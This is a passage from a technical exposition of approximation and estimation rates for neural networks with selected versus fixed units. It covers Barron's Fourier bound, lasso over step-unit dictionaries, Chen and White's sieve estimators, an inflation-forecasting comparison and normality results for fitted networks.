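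Maiorov and Meir proved that if we know only that the target has s derivatives, selecting logistic units improves the rate K^(−s/d) by at most a logarithmic factor. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a different class of targets for which selection helps a great deal when there are many inputs.

### Adding up the slopes of the waves

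Most functions of d inputs are sums, or integrals, of waves. Each wave has a frequency ω, a list of d numbers that gives its direction and how fast it oscillates, and a height |F(ω)|, where F is the Fourier transform of the function. Barron's condition is that

C = ∫ |ω| |F(ω)| dω

is finite. The steepest slope of a wave is its height times the length of ω, so C adds up the steepest slopes of all the waves. It follows that the slope of the function never exceeds C.

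A single wave of height 1 and frequency ω has C = |ω| for any number of inputs. For the bell curve e^(−|x|²/2) with d inputs, C is the average length of a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, which is 3.08 for ten inputs and always below √d. Barron also shows that C is finite if the function has s square-integrable derivatives for some whole number s above 1 + d/2, so seven derivatives are enough for ten inputs.

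Suppose that the inputs lie in a ball of radius r around zero, with any distribution. Barron proved that for every K, some network with K units, plus the constant f(0), has a mean squared error of at most

(2rC)²/K.

The activation can be any bounded function that tends to 0 at −∞ and to 1 at +∞. The absolute values of the outer weights add up to at most 2rC. The number of inputs affects the bound only through C, and the input can even be a signal (a function of time). Barron gives an example of a target that takes signals as input and has C at most 1, for which the bound on the unit ball is 4/K.

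### Averaging K randomly drawn units

The proof first replaces every wave by steps. A wave varies only along the direction of ω, and the ball is 2r wide in that direction, so the wave's total rise and fall is at most 2r|ω||F(ω)|. A staircase with many small stairs can follow the wave as closely as desired, with stair heights that add up to no more than this total. Each stair is a step unit, which is 0 on one side of a hyperplane and 1 on the other. So f − f(0) is a weighted sum of step units, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 2rC.

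Let V be the sum of these absolute values, which is at most 2rC, and divide each value by V to get a probability. Draw K step units independently with these probabilities and give each the outer weight V/K, with a minus sign if its weight in the original sum was negative. At any input x, the network's output is then an average of K independent random numbers, each with mean f(x) − f(0) and absolute value at most 2rC, so its variance is at most (2rC)²/K. The mean squared error over all inputs, averaged over the draws, has the same bound, so at least one draw gives a network with error at most (2rC)²/K.

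Sigmoids with large inner weights can replace the steps. For logistic units, Barron shows that the same rate holds if the inner weights, multiplied by r, are allowed to be as large as √K ln K, which is about 900 for K = 10,000 units.

The probabilities come from the target's own Fourier transform. A random network with a distribution chosen in advance lacks this information.

Barron credits the sampling argument to Bernard Maurey. He adds that the bound drops to (rC)²/K for an activation that ranges from −1/2 to 1/2. For the bell curve with ten inputs and r = 1, this bound is 9.5/K. The curve only varies between 0.61 and 1 on this ball, so approximating it by the constant 0.8 gives a squared error of at most 0.04. The bound falls below 0.04 only with more than about 240 units.

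### The same targets with K functions fixed in advance

Barron also proved that no set of K functions chosen in advance, whether or not they are units, can bring the squared error below order K^(−2/d) for all targets with the same C.

The cosines cos(2πk·x) are orthogonal on the unit cube, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over the cube. Here k is a list of d nonnegative integers with sum at most m. The number of these cosines grows like m^d, and with ten inputs and m = 7 there are 19,448. On a cube, the definition of C should measure ω by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so each cosine belongs to the class if its amplitude is C/(2πm).

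Any K fixed functions span a space of at most K dimensions. Suppose there are at least 2K cosines, orthogonal and with squared length 1. For any 2K of them, the squared lengths of the projections onto this space add up to at most K, so at least one cosine has at least half of its squared length outside the space. With that cosine as the target, the error is at least C/(4πm), and m only has to grow like K^(1/d) to supply enough cosines. A network that can select cosine units reproduces this target exactly with one unit.

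The lower bound of order K^(−2/d) cannot be improved, because for periodic targets a Fourier series with the K lowest frequencies reaches it. The omitted waves have frequencies above order K^(1/d), and their amplitudes sum to at most order C/K^(1/d). Squaring this sum gives the rate K^(−2/d).

With ten inputs, the squared error of the fixed functions falls like K^(−0.2), so reducing the error to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many functions, compared with 10 times as many selected units.

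The advantage of selection grows slowly, though. With ten inputs, selection guarantees a squared error of at most C²/K, and the lower bound for fixed functions is C²/(4πm)². The guarantee falls below the lower bound only beyond about 7,700 units, and at a million units it is 28 times smaller.

### The best possible rates

The sampling argument ignores similarities between units. A better scheme divides the dictionary into K groups of similar units and draws one unit from each, so the variance comes only from differences within groups. A step unit depends on d numbers (d − 1 for the direction and one for the bias), so with K groups the parameters within a group differ by about K^(−1/d). Two units in the same group differ only on a strip or wedge about that wide, so their mean squared difference is of order K^(−1/d). The squared error therefore falls from order K^(−1) to order K^(−1−1/d).

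Siegel and Xu (2022), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths*, extended this idea to powers of ReLU, whose units change more smoothly with their parameters. This gives the rate in the previous section for limits of σ_k networks with a bounded sum of absolute outer weights. They also proved that the rate is optimal and that it holds for step units (k = 0). The squared error is of order K^(−1−(2k+1)/d), compared with K^(−(2k+1)/d) for the best K fixed functions. The lower bounds also cover sigmoidal activations of bounded variation, such as the logistic function.

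The step-unit class is larger than Barron's because it contains the steps themselves, whose C is infinite. This is why fixed functions do worse on it than K^(−2/d). For Barron's class, Siegel and Xu (2020), in *High-Order Approximation Rates for Shallow Neural Networks*, found that the optimal squared-error rate for cosine units is K^(−1−2/d). The table compares the three classes for ten inputs.

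| Targets | Selected units | More units needed for a tenth of the error | Fixed functions | More functions needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barron's class, cosine units | K^(−1.2) | 6.8 times | K^(−0.2) | 100,000 times |
| Limits of step networks | K^(−1.1) | 8.1 times | K^(−0.1) | 10 billion times |
| Limits of ReLU networks | K^(−1.3) | 5.9 times | K^(−0.3) | about 2,200 times |

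In every row the exponents differ by 1, so selecting units reduces the squared error by a factor of K. Siegel and Xu's 2020 paper shows that, for ReLU^k activations, the error falls faster when the Fourier transform decays faster than Barron's condition requires. The rate for the unsquared error can improve up to K^(−(k+1)) times a logarithm, for any number of inputs.

### Fitting selected units to noisy data

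An estimator must select the network's units using n noisy observations. In his 1994 paper, Barron analysed the most direct method, which restricts all the inner and outer weights to a fine grid and picks the K-unit network on the grid with the smallest sum of squared errors. The observations must lie in a known interval, to which the estimator truncates its predictions, and the activation must not have jumps.

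A K-unit network has about Kd weights, and the grid offers some power of n values for each, so the logarithm of the number of candidate networks is of order Kd log n. This logarithm takes the place of the number of coefficients in the estimation error, and the squared error is at most of order

C²/K + (Kd/n) log n.

The two terms balance at K = C√(n/(d log n)), and the squared error is then of order C√((d log n)/n). If C is unknown, the analyst can choose K by penalizing the network's complexity and get an error of the same order.

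With a million observations, ten inputs, and C and all other constants set to 1, the best number of selected units is about 85, and each error term is about 0.012. On the same targets, a fixed basis has error terms K/n and K^(−0.2), which balance at K = 100,000 units, where each is 0.1. Reducing the error tenfold takes a million times as much data with the fixed basis and somewhat more than 100 times as much with the selected units.

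Barron's exponent of 1/2 is close to the best possible. For limits of step networks, the entropy that Siegel and Xu computed in 2022 implies an optimal squared error of order n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)), up to logarithms. With d = 10 inputs, the exponent is about 0.52. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) establishes the optimal rates for Barron's Fourier classes and proves that deep ReLU networks can achieve them.

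### The lasso over M candidate units

Barron's estimator searches over inner weights, so it gives up the linear model. It is possible to get the linear model back without giving up selection. Fix M candidate units in advance, with M much larger than n, so that the matrix G of unit values has M columns. Then choose all M outer weights to minimise

‖y − Gc‖²/n + λ Σ_j |c_j|.

This is the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced for linear regression. The objective is convex, so every local minimum is global. The penalty sets most of the outer weights exactly to zero, and there is always a solution with at most n nonzero weights.

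When M is at most n, ordinary least squares with M candidates has an estimation error of vM/n, where v is the noise variance. The lasso replaces M with log M.

Let c be any list of outer weights whose absolute values add up to T, and let A² be the mean squared gap between Gc and the true values. Let ĉ be the lasso's choice, with absolute values adding up to T̂. Since ĉ minimises the criterion, its value there is no larger than at c. Substituting y = F + e, where F holds the true values and e the noise, and cancelling the common terms gives

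squared error of ĉ ≤ A² + (2/n) e·G(ĉ − c) + λT − λT̂.

The noise term is at most 2(T + T̂) times the largest of the M numbers |e·G_j|/n, where G_j is column j. Suppose that the noise is normal and each unit has a mean square of at most 1. Each of these numbers is then the size of a normal variable with standard deviation at most √(v/n), and the largest of M such numbers is about √(2v ln M/n) at most. Choose λ to be twice that. The noise term is then at most λ(T + T̂), the T̂ terms cancel, and

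squared error ≤ A² + 2λT = A² + 4T√(2v ln M/n).

With a million observations and v = 1, the second term is 0.021T for a million candidates and 0.030T for a trillion. Least squares on a million linearly independent candidates would fit the data exactly, including the noise, and have an error of 1.

Massart and Meynet (2010), in *An ℓ1-Oracle Inequality for the Lasso*, proved a bound of this form for the expected error, with λ at least 4√(v/n)(√(ln M) + 1). They assume normal noise and units with a mean square of at most 1, but make no assumptions about the target or how similar the units are. Faster guarantees for the lasso require the candidates to be far from redundant, whereas neighbouring units on a fine grid are almost identical.

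Their bound also covers λT̂, so the outer weights of the fitted network stay moderate whenever a good network with moderate outer weights exists. The sampling argument then applies to the fitted network. Drawing K of its units with probabilities proportional to their absolute outer weights gives a network with K equal-sized outer weights and adds at most T̂²/K to the squared error. An analyst can use this to shrink a fitted network with thousands of units.

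### From a finite list to every step unit

The number of candidates, M, grows fast with the number of inputs. If the grid has spacing 1/n in each of the d parameters of a step unit, M is about n^d. With ten inputs and a million observations, M is about 10^60, but its natural logarithm is only 138, so the error term in the last example becomes 0.066T.

For step units a grid is unnecessary. Two units that divide the observed inputs in the same way have identical columns in G, so the fit cannot tell them apart. Hyperplanes can divide n points in at most (n + 1)^(d+1) ways, and Massart and Meynet proved their bound for the dictionary of all step units with this number in place of M. The penalty must satisfy

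λ ≥ 28√(v/n) (√((d + 1) ln(n + 1)) + 4).

For a target with total outer weight T, the squared error is then of order T√((d log n)/n), the same as in Barron's 1994 theorem, but the constants are large. With ten inputs, a million observations and v = 1, λ has to be at least 0.46, so for T = 1 the guarantee is hardly better than predicting zero. For the same number of columns, the argument above allows λ to be about 0.035.

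### More inputs than observations

When d is larger than n, the bound √((d log n)/n) is useless. *Risk Bounds for High-dimensional Ridge Function Combinations Including Neural Networks* (2016) replaces d with its logarithm, at the price of a smaller exponent. For targets with a finite Fourier norm v_f similar to C, the squared error is at most of order

(v_f⁴ (log d)/n)^(1/3).

The estimator is either penalised least squares or a version that adds units greedily. When it chooses from a continuum of units, the bound is of order ((log d)/n)^(1/3), where d is the number of inputs and n the number of observations. The exponent rises to 2/5 if it chooses from a suitable finite set instead. The bound with exponent 1/3 is smaller than √((d log n)/n) once d exceeds roughly the cube root of n. With 10,000 inputs and 10,000 observations, and all constants set to 1, the two bounds are about 0.1 and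 3.

When the number of inputs d is small relative to n, the same work obtains the exponent 1/2 + 1/(2(d + 3)), which is 0.54 for ten inputs. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Ridge Combinations Including Neural Nets* (Klusowski and Barron, 2017) proved that the dependence on d has the right form, since the smallest possible worst-case error is a power of d/n when d is well below n and a power of (log d)/n when d is well above n.

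### Estimators that are linear in the data

The lasso's model is linear in its M outer weights, like the fixed-basis networks of the earlier sections. But its estimate is not a linear function of the observations y, because y determines which weights are zero. Least squares on K fixed units, ridge regression and kernel methods give predictions that are linear in y. Their prediction at x has the form Σ_i y_i φ_i(x), where the φ_i depend on the inputs but not on y.

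Hayakawa and Suzuki, in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, showed that the worst-case squared error of linear estimators over a class equals their worst-case squared error over its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members. Knowing that the target belongs to a small class therefore doesn't help a linear estimator if the convex hull of that class is large. The theorem also covers estimators that add a fixed function to a linear estimator.

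To see why, write each y_i as f(x_i) plus noise. For fixed inputs and noise, the prediction error at x is a linear function of the target f, plus a term that doesn't depend on f. Its square is a convex function of f, so the expected squared error for an average of several targets is at most the average of their expected squared errors, and therefore at most the largest of them.

This applies to targets that consist of one step unit with an outer weight between −T and T. Their convex hull contains every network of step units with total absolute outer weight T, however many units it has. A linear estimator's worst-case error is therefore as large on single units as on the entire class. Hayakawa and Suzuki prove that, with one input, its worst-case squared error is at least of order n^(−1/2), even if the target has only one jump. Fitting the position of the jump gives an error of order 1/n,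 up to logarithms. For a million observations, ignoring constants and logarithms, these errors are 0.001 and 0.000001.

The advantage in this example comes from choosing the unit after seeing the data, not from depth, although Hayakawa and Suzuki present it as an advantage of deep learning. A single hidden layer with one selected step unit represents the target, and least squares over the position of the jump is easy with one input.

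The difference grows with the number of inputs, d. For limits of step networks, the best linear sieve balances K/n against K^(−1/d) and reaches the rate n^(−1/(d+1)), while the optimal rate over all estimators is n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)). With one input, these rates are n^(−1/2) and n^(−2/3). If we set all constants to 1 and ignore logarithms, they are 0.28 and 0.0007 with ten inputs and a million observations.

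### Constants that grow with the number of inputs

The exponent in Barron's bound does not depend on d, but C can grow exponentially with d. Barron notes that this happens for many radial functions and many products of one-variable functions.

The Fourier transform of a product g(x_1)g(x_2)⋯g(x_d) is also a product. Let a be the integral of the absolute value of the Fourier transform of g. Then C is at least a constant times a^(d−1). If a = 1.5, a^(d−1) is 38 for ten inputs and about 130,000 for thirty. The number of units needed is proportional to C², so it grows from about 1,500 to 16 billion, times a constant. For the bell curve, a^(d−1) does not grow with d, because the Fourier transform is positive and so a = g(0) = 1.

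A large C is even worse for a fixed basis. Barron's lower bound on its squared error is of order (C/d)²K^(−2/d), so the number of functions K needed for a given error grows at least as fast as C^d.

Even a constant that grows slowly can be too large to be useful. One of Barron's examples is the function that compares two whole numbers of d binary digits each, with the 2d digits as inputs. He shows that C is at most 2πd(d + 1). For ten digits this bound is about 691, so C²/K guarantees a squared error of 0.01 only with about 48 million units, although there are only about a million possible inputs. One step unit computes the function exactly, since the first number is larger exactly when the sum of the digit differences, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on, is positive.

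So a large C doesn't mean that a target is hard to approximate. The majority function, which is 1 if at least half of its binary inputs are 1, is another single step unit, but its Fourier norm is not bounded by any power of d. The classes of Siegel and Xu avoid this problem because every single unit has total weight 1 in them. However, the total weight of an arbitrary target is harder to determine than its Fourier transform.

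### Finding the units

The selection theorems assume that the estimator finds the best network, or nearly the best. Barron pointed out in 1993 that finding such a network may be the main obstacle. He knew of no algorithm that provably produces accurate estimates for his class in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, and the 2016 paper on risk bounds still discusses the lack of efficient algorithms.

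Adding one unit at a time simplifies the search. Each step shrinks the current network slightly and adds the new unit that reduces the squared error most, without otherwise changing the earlier units. Barron uses a lemma of Lee Jones to show that the squared error after K steps is still of order 1/K. Each step searches over the d + 2 weights of one unit instead of all K(d + 2) weights at once, but this smaller search can still have many local minima. For step units, it means finding the half-space where the current residuals have the largest sum, which is NP-hard when the number of inputs can grow.

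The lasso shifts the difficulty to the number of columns. With few inputs, a lasso over all step units can be computed, because the fit needs only one column for each way of dividing the observed points. With two inputs, a line can divide 100 points in at most 9,902 ways, counting which side gets the value 1, and a lasso with 9,902 columns is a routine computation. With ten inputs, there can be as many as 35 trillion ways to divide 100 points. Massart and Meynet write that no algorithm can approximate the lasso over an infinite dictionary and that their result for all step units is purely theoretical, which is too pessimistic when there are few inputs.

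The logarithm of 35 trillion is 31, so the extra columns reduce accuracy only slightly, but they make the computation prohibitively long. Most users avoid listing the candidates and instead use gradient descent to adjust the inner weights of a moderate number of units, though this is not guaranteed to find the units whose existence the theorems establish.

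## Econometric estimators that fit the inner weights too

The lasso chooses among units listed beforehand. Instead, econometricians have mostly fitted the inner and outer weights of a K-unit network together by least squares, letting K grow with the sample size. Barron credits the econometrician Halbert White with the first proof, in 1990, that the error of such fits goes to zero. These networks are a nonlinear sieve, so neither the projection formula nor the Kolmogorov width applies to them.

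Chen and colleagues fit networks of the form

f(x) = c_0 + Σ_j c_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to K,

subject to

|c_0| + Σ_j |c_j| ≤ T, |w_j| ≤ R and |b_j| ≤ Q.

T, R and Q are constants, and only K grows with n. The activation σ can be any sigmoid with a bounded slope, such as the logistic function.

### Why fitted units need bounds

Least squares on K fixed units needs no such limits. Its estimation error is vK/n however large the outer weights become. When least squares also fits the inner weights, a best fit may not exist. For example, suppose the target is the hump σ′(x). Two units with outer weights 1/h and −1/h give [σ(x + h) − σ(x)]/h, which gets arbitrarily close to the hump as h shrinks, but no two-unit network equals it. Without a bound on the outer weights, least squares would therefore keep shrinking h forever. The bounds confine the weights to a closed and bounded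 set, on which a continuous criterion always has a minimum. Shen and colleagues use this fact to prove that their estimator exists.

The bounds also limit how much noise the network can fit. For a tolerance η, the covering number N(η) is the smallest number of functions such that every network in the class lies within η of one of them. Fitting the best of N functions to noise is like the lasso's search over M columns, which added a factor of log M to the estimation error. Here the estimation error is roughly v log N/n, with log N in place of K.

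As Barron did in 1994, one can estimate log N by putting all the weights on a fine grid. Shen and colleagues use the bound

log N(η) ≤ D log( eDT² / ((T − 4)η) ), with D = K(d + 2) + 1 and T > 4.

For 100 units, ten inputs, T = 10 and η = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 18,600, compared with 100 for fixed units. The twelve weights per unit account for a factor of 12 and the logarithm for a factor of about 15. This is an upper limit, and the increase from fitting the units may be much smaller.

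T enters only through a logarithm, so it can grow like a power of n without much harm. The limit R on the inner weights matters even less for the logistic function, because a very steep logistic unit is nearly a step, and steps can divide the observed inputs in only a limited number of ways. For σ = sin the limit is essential, because a single unit sin(wx) with a large enough w can match any pattern of signs at n suitably placed inputs.

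### Chen and White's convergence rate

Chen and White (1999), in *Improved rates and asymptotic normality for nonparametric neural network estimators*, improved the exponent 1/2 in Barron's approximation bound. For targets that meet a smoothness condition, their networks reach an error of order

K^(−1/2 − α/(d+1)),

where α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the smoothness of the activation. Chen and colleagues use α = 1 for sigmoids with bounded slopes and targets that satisfy Barron's condition. The extra term comes from dividing the units into K groups, as in the proof for step units. A unit has d + 1 inner parameters, so within a group they differ by about K^(−1/(d+1)). Because the slope of σ is bounded, the units in a group differ by the same order.

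The estimation error, before squaring, is of order √(K log K/n). Setting the two errors equal gives K of order (n/log n)^((d+1)/(2(d+2))) and a root-mean-square error of order

(n/log n)^(−(d+3)/(4(d+2))).

The table evaluates this for a million observations, with all constants set to 1.

| Inputs d | Approximation error | Exponent of n/log n | Units K | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
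| 1 | K^(−1) | 1/3 | 42 | 0.024 |
| 2 | K^(−0.83) | 0.313 | 66 | 0.030 |
| 10 | K^(−0.59) | 0.271 | 169 | 0.048 |
| Limit as d grows | K^(−0.5) | 1/4 | 269 | 0.061 |

The limiting exponent of 1/4 is Barron's exponent for all d, so the improvement over Barron's rate is large for one input and slight for ten. The exponent does not increase when the target is smoother than the theorem requires, whereas the exponent in McCaffrey and Gallant's older rate does. For two inputs and ten derivatives, their exponent is 0.37, compared with 0.313 here.

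The proof by Chen and colleagues has a gap for logistic units. It assumes that every target satisfying Barron's condition is a limit of networks with the same fixed bounds, R on the inner weights and T on the outer weights. A logistic unit with |w| ≤ R is analytic for complex inputs within π/R of the real line, and so is every limit of sums of such units whose outer weights stay within T. The function |x|^(3/2), brought smoothly down to zero away from the origin, satisfies Barron's condition but has an infinite second derivative at 0, so it is not a limit of these networks.

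Shen and colleagues repair the argument by letting R grow with n. Steep units change abruptly with their parameters, so grouping them helps less. The approximation error becomes K^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)), and the exponent of n/log n becomes (d + 1)/(4d + 2). This exponent is still 1/3 for one input, but for ten it falls from 0.271 to 0.262. The resulting rate equals, up to logarithms, the optimal rate for limits of step networks.

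Chen and colleagues get the same rate for two other kinds of unit. A radial basis unit is a bell curve around a fitted centre, and a ridgelet is a short wave along a fitted direction. They suspect that ridgelets allow a faster rate, because the proof uses little of the ridgelets' smoothness. The rates also hold for estimates of the conditional median, and for time series in which the dependence between observations weakens fast enough as they get further apart in time. Economists need the time-series result because most macroeconomic data are time series.

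### Targets that favour each sieve

Functions of one input with one integrable derivative have a limited total rise and fall, but their slopes can be arbitrarily steep. For these functions, linear wavelet sieves have an error of order n^(−1/4), according to a 1998 result by Chen and Xiaotong Shen. Fitted networks have an error of order (n/log n)^(−1/3).

With K fixed wavelets, the resolution is about 1/K everywhere. If the target rises by 1 over a much shorter stretch, the fit is off by order 1 on a stretch of length 1/K, so the squared error is about 1/K. Balancing this against K/n gives the slower rate. A fitted network can put its steps where the target rises, so each of K steps covers 1/K of the total rise and the squared error is about 1/K². Balancing this against K log n/n gives the faster rate.

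With all constants set to 1, the network's error is smaller than that of the fixed list of wavelets only beyond about 5,500 observations. At a million observations the network's error is 0.024 and the fixed list's is 0.032, and at a billion they are 0.0027 and 0.0056. The slower rate comes from fixing the list, not from using wavelets. An estimator that keeps only the wavelets with large estimated coefficients is no longer linear, and it also reaches the rate n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors.

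When smoothness is the only reason to believe that a target satisfies Barron's condition, the comparison reverses and the linear sieve has the better guarantee. For a target with s derivatives, a linear sieve reaches Stone's exponent s/(2s + d), which equals Chen and White's exponent for the network at s = d(d + 3)/(2(d + 1)). For ten inputs, that is 5.9 derivatives, but smoothness alone guarantees Barron's condition only from seven derivatives on. At seven derivatives, Stone's exponent is 0.292, compared with 0.271 for the network. The same ordering holds for every d.

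Networks have the advantage for rough targets with a simple structure, such as |w·x|^(3/2) with ten inputs and an unknown direction w. This function has just under two derivatives, so the linear sieve's guaranteed convergence rate has an exponent of about 0.14, half the network's. With a million observations, the errors are about 0.14 for the sieve and 0.05 for the network.

### Forecasting US inflation

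Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on US inflation, using data from 1948 to 1995. They forecast inflation from its own past values and the GDP gap, the percentage by which output differs from its trend. Their networks were semiparametric, meaning that each forecast was the sum of a linear regression and a network with fitted units.

For each quarter from 1986 to 1995, Chen and colleagues refitted every model on the data up to the previous quarter and forecast one quarter ahead, which gave 40 forecasts per model. They used the Schwarz criterion, which penalises the number of coefficients, to choose up to five lags of each variable and up to five units. They restarted each search five times to avoid poor local minima, which brought the total to 5,000 fitted models for each activation.

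| Model | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Test against linear, squared errors | Test against linear, absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.078 | 0.842 | | |
| Linear plus logistic units | 0.931 | 0.837 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Linear plus radial basis units | 0.898 | 0.805 | 2.07 | 1.01 |
| Linear plus ridgelets | 0.884 | 0.783 | 1.98 | 1.52 |

The last two columns give the Diebold–Mariano statistic, the average difference in loss divided by its standard error. It is approximately standard normal if the two models are equally accurate, so values above 1.96 are significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

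The ridgelet model reduced the mean squared error by 18%, so its typical error was 0.94 percentage points of annual inflation instead of 1.04. Two of the six statistics exceed 1.96, both narrowly and neither for absolute errors. Chen and colleagues judge the results against a 50% significance level, which requires a value of only 0.67. The evidence for a real improvement is weak, particularly for the logistic units.

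The forecasts also provide little evidence about the convergence rates. The criterion most often selected a single unit, so the typical model was a linear regression with one curved term, whereas the theorems concern a growing K. Chen and colleagues also tried networks without the linear part, and these forecast worse than the linear model. Their theorems assume stationary data, whose distribution does not change over time, but two standard tests gave conflicting results on whether inflation was stationary.

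### Normal distributions without identifiable weights

A regression coefficient normally comes with a standard error. The weights of a fitted network cannot have one in the usual sense, because different weights can produce the same function. Shen and colleagues use the target

f0(x) = −1 + σ(2x + 1) − σ(−x + 1)

with logistic σ. Since σ(−u) = 1 − σ(u), this is also −2 + σ(2x + 1) + σ(x − 1), so even an analyst who knows that K = 2 cannot recover the weights. A theorem that C. F. Jeff Wu proved in 1981 makes the problem precise. Least squares can find the true parameters as n grows only if the summed squared difference between the functions of any two parameter lists grows without limit. For two lists that give the same function, the sum is always zero.

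Shen and colleagues fitted a two-unit network to 500 observations of this target with a noise variance of 0.01. The mean squared residual was 0.0106, and they report a close fit except in the tails, although the estimated inner weights were 0.82 and 1.30 instead of 2 and −1. The printed estimates cannot all be right, because the logistic formula with those estimates gives −1.49 at x = 0, where the target is −1.

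Inference therefore has to concern the function. In the published version of 2023, Shen and colleagues prove that

(1/√n) Σ_i [f̂(x_i) − f0(x_i)]

is approximately normal with mean zero and the noise variance v, where f̂ is the fitted network. They require, among other conditions, that K(d + 2)T log(KT(d + 2)) grow more slowly than n^(1/4).

The reason is simpler than the proof. The network contains a constant c_0. If the bound T does not restrict it, least squares sets the derivative with respect to c_0 to zero, which means that the residuals y_i − f̂(x_i) add up to zero. Substituting y_i = f0(x_i) + e_i gives

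Σ_i [f̂(x_i) − f0(x_i)] = Σ_i e_i

exactly. The central limit theorem does the rest. The equation holds for any number of units, including none, and for any target, so the normal distribution carries no information about whether the network fits well.

Their simulations agree with this. They drew 200 samples for each of three targets (the two-unit network, a sum of a sine and a cosine, and a function with a kink) and used networks of about two units. Two standard tests never rejected normality, and the p-values hardly depended on the target. With 100 observations, the Shapiro–Wilk p-values were 0.098, 0.095 and 0.095. If the three sets of simulations used the same random errors, the equation above implies that the statistics are identical except for optimisation error.

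Shen and colleagues propose using the result to test whether f0 equals a given function h. By the same equation, the test statistic is Σ_i [y_i − h(x_i)]/√n, which does not involve the network. It detects only differences between f0 and h that do not average to zero over the inputs. They acknowledge that the test may therefore have little power.

Shen and colleagues' simulations of accuracy are more informative. They let K grow like n^(1/4) and set the noise variance to 0.49. Going from 50 to 2,000 observations reduced the mean squared error from 0.033 to 0.0029 for the network target, from 0.060 to 0.0097 for the waves and from 0.62 to 0.017 for the function with a kink. But the error for the function with a kink rose from 0.25 at 200 observations to 0.33 at 500, and they suggest that the extra unit added variance.

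Chen and White's normality theorem covers more useful quantities, such as the average slope of the target. Suppose that the input is standard normal. Integration by parts shows that the average slope of f equals the average of x f(x), so it weights the function by g(x) = x. If the network class can move f̂ slightly in the direction of g, least squares makes the residuals nearly uncorrelated with g:

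(1/n) Σ_i [y_i − f̂(x_i)] g(x_i) ≈ 0.

The error in the average slope is then about (1/n) Σ_i e_i g(x_i), which is approximately normal because it is an average of independent terms. The equation for the constant is the case g = 1. The argument uses only the fitted function, not the particular weights that produced it.

The approximation leaves remainders of the order of the squared error of f̂, which must be small compared with n^(−1/2), so the root-mean-square error must fall faster than n^(−1/4). Barron's rate, (n/log n)^(−1/4), is slightly too slow. Chen and White's rate is fast enough for every d because its exponent always exceeds 1/4. This is the main benefit of their improvement, but it can require very large samples. With all constants set to 1, their rate falls below n^(−1/4) only when n exceeds (log n)^(d+3), which takes about 5,500 observations for one input, 330,000 for two and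 10^22 for ten.

Shen and colleagues add the practical objection that applying Chen and White's theorem requires calculating a series of covariances, which may be hard. Their own statistic needs only the noise variance, which they estimate with the mean squared residual.

### Controlled weights in deeper networks

The counting argument applies to any target class that networks with bounded weights can approximate well. The theorems of Mhaskar and Pinkus for targets with s derivatives do not bound the weights, so *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (February 2026) lists them as offering no learning guarantee. This objection applies only to networks whose inner weights are fitted.

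The error bound depends on the logarithm of the weights' size. If the outer weights must grow exponentially in K^(1/d), log N is of order K^(1+1/d) instead of K log n, and the guaranteed squared error is n^(−2s/(2s+d+1)), up to logarithms. For two inputs, two derivatives and a million observations, this rate gives 0.00037, compared with 0.0001 for Stone's rate.

The 2026 paper avoids the loss by adding layers. In a network with several hidden layers, the units of each layer take the outputs of the previous layer as inputs. The theorem concerns least squares over fully connected networks of depth 7, which means six hidden layers and an output layer. The activation must be infinitely differentiable, not a polynomial and bounded in slope, and it must resemble either a step or a ReLU from far away. Logistic units, tanh and the newer activations GELU and SiLU all qualify. For targets whose derivatives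 up to order s are at most 1, with normal noise and predictions cut off at ±2, the expected squared error is at most of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)) log n.

This is Stone's rate with an extra logarithmic factor. The depth is the same for every s, and the inputs can have any distribution on the cube. Depth 6 is enough if the error only has to be small on average over the cube.

The proof cuts the cube into q^(2d) fine cells and approximates the target by a polynomial on each. One unit per fine cell would make the layers far too wide, so the first layers find which of q^d coarse cells contains the input and where in that cell it lies. Later layers find the fine cell from this position. The q^(2d) coefficients go into the matrix of weights between two layers of about q^d units each. As in Mhaskar's construction, finite differences produce the powers and products.

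Earlier guarantees for smooth activations at constant depth hold only if the number of nonzero weights is limited. Fitting such a network requires searching over which weights are nonzero, which is impractical. The new theorem does not need this limit.

The weights are "controlled" only in that their bound grows like a power of n. With a million observations, two derivatives and all constants set to 1, the bound on each weight is 10^14 for two inputs and 10^30 for ten. These large values do no harm in the theorem because the bound enters through a logarithm, but weights of that size would be hardly usable in double precision.

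Later results suggest that the extra layers are unnecessary. The tanh networks of Fu and Wang and of Bi and Deng achieve approximation error of order K^(−s/d) with a single hidden layer and weights that grow only polynomially in K. If the inputs have a bounded density, the counting argument then gives Stone's rate, up to a logarithm, for least squares over all one-hidden-layer tanh networks of that size. Least squares on the fixed units of those constructions also attains this rate, without fitting any inner weights.

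ReLU networks of fixed depth cannot adapt to every s. With one input, a ReLU network is a chain of straight lines, and with L − 1 hidden layers of width M it has at most about M^(L−1) of them. Since P straight pieces approximate a curve with an error of order P^(−2) at best, the worst-case error of a network of depth L is at least of order

(M log M)^(−2 min(L−1, s)).

At depth 7, the cap takes effect only when the target has more than six derivatives. The bound is for approximation with one input. The paper gives no corresponding lower bound for networks fitted to noisy data, and makes the comparison by experiment.

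In the experiment, networks with one hidden layer and tanh, GELU or ReLU activations learned a smooth target made of random waves. Each network trained with Adam on the full sample, with the learning rate and the penalty on squared weights tuned over the same grid for every activation. The paper averages the errors over five runs. The error fell faster with the sample size for tanh and GELU than for ReLU, though the paper acknowledges that differences in optimisation may have contributed. Because the networks had only one hidden layer, the result is relevant to the ReLU cap but does not test the theorem for depth 7.

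## Networks trained by gradient descent

Most theorems on fitted networks concern the exact minimum of the squared error. In practice, people start from random weights and run gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. If the inner weights hardly move, the trained network is close to a linear expansion in functions determined by the random start, and the theory of linear sieves applies. That theory no longer describes the network if the inner weights move far. Both cases occur, depending mainly on the size of the starting weights.

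### Random units too steep to move

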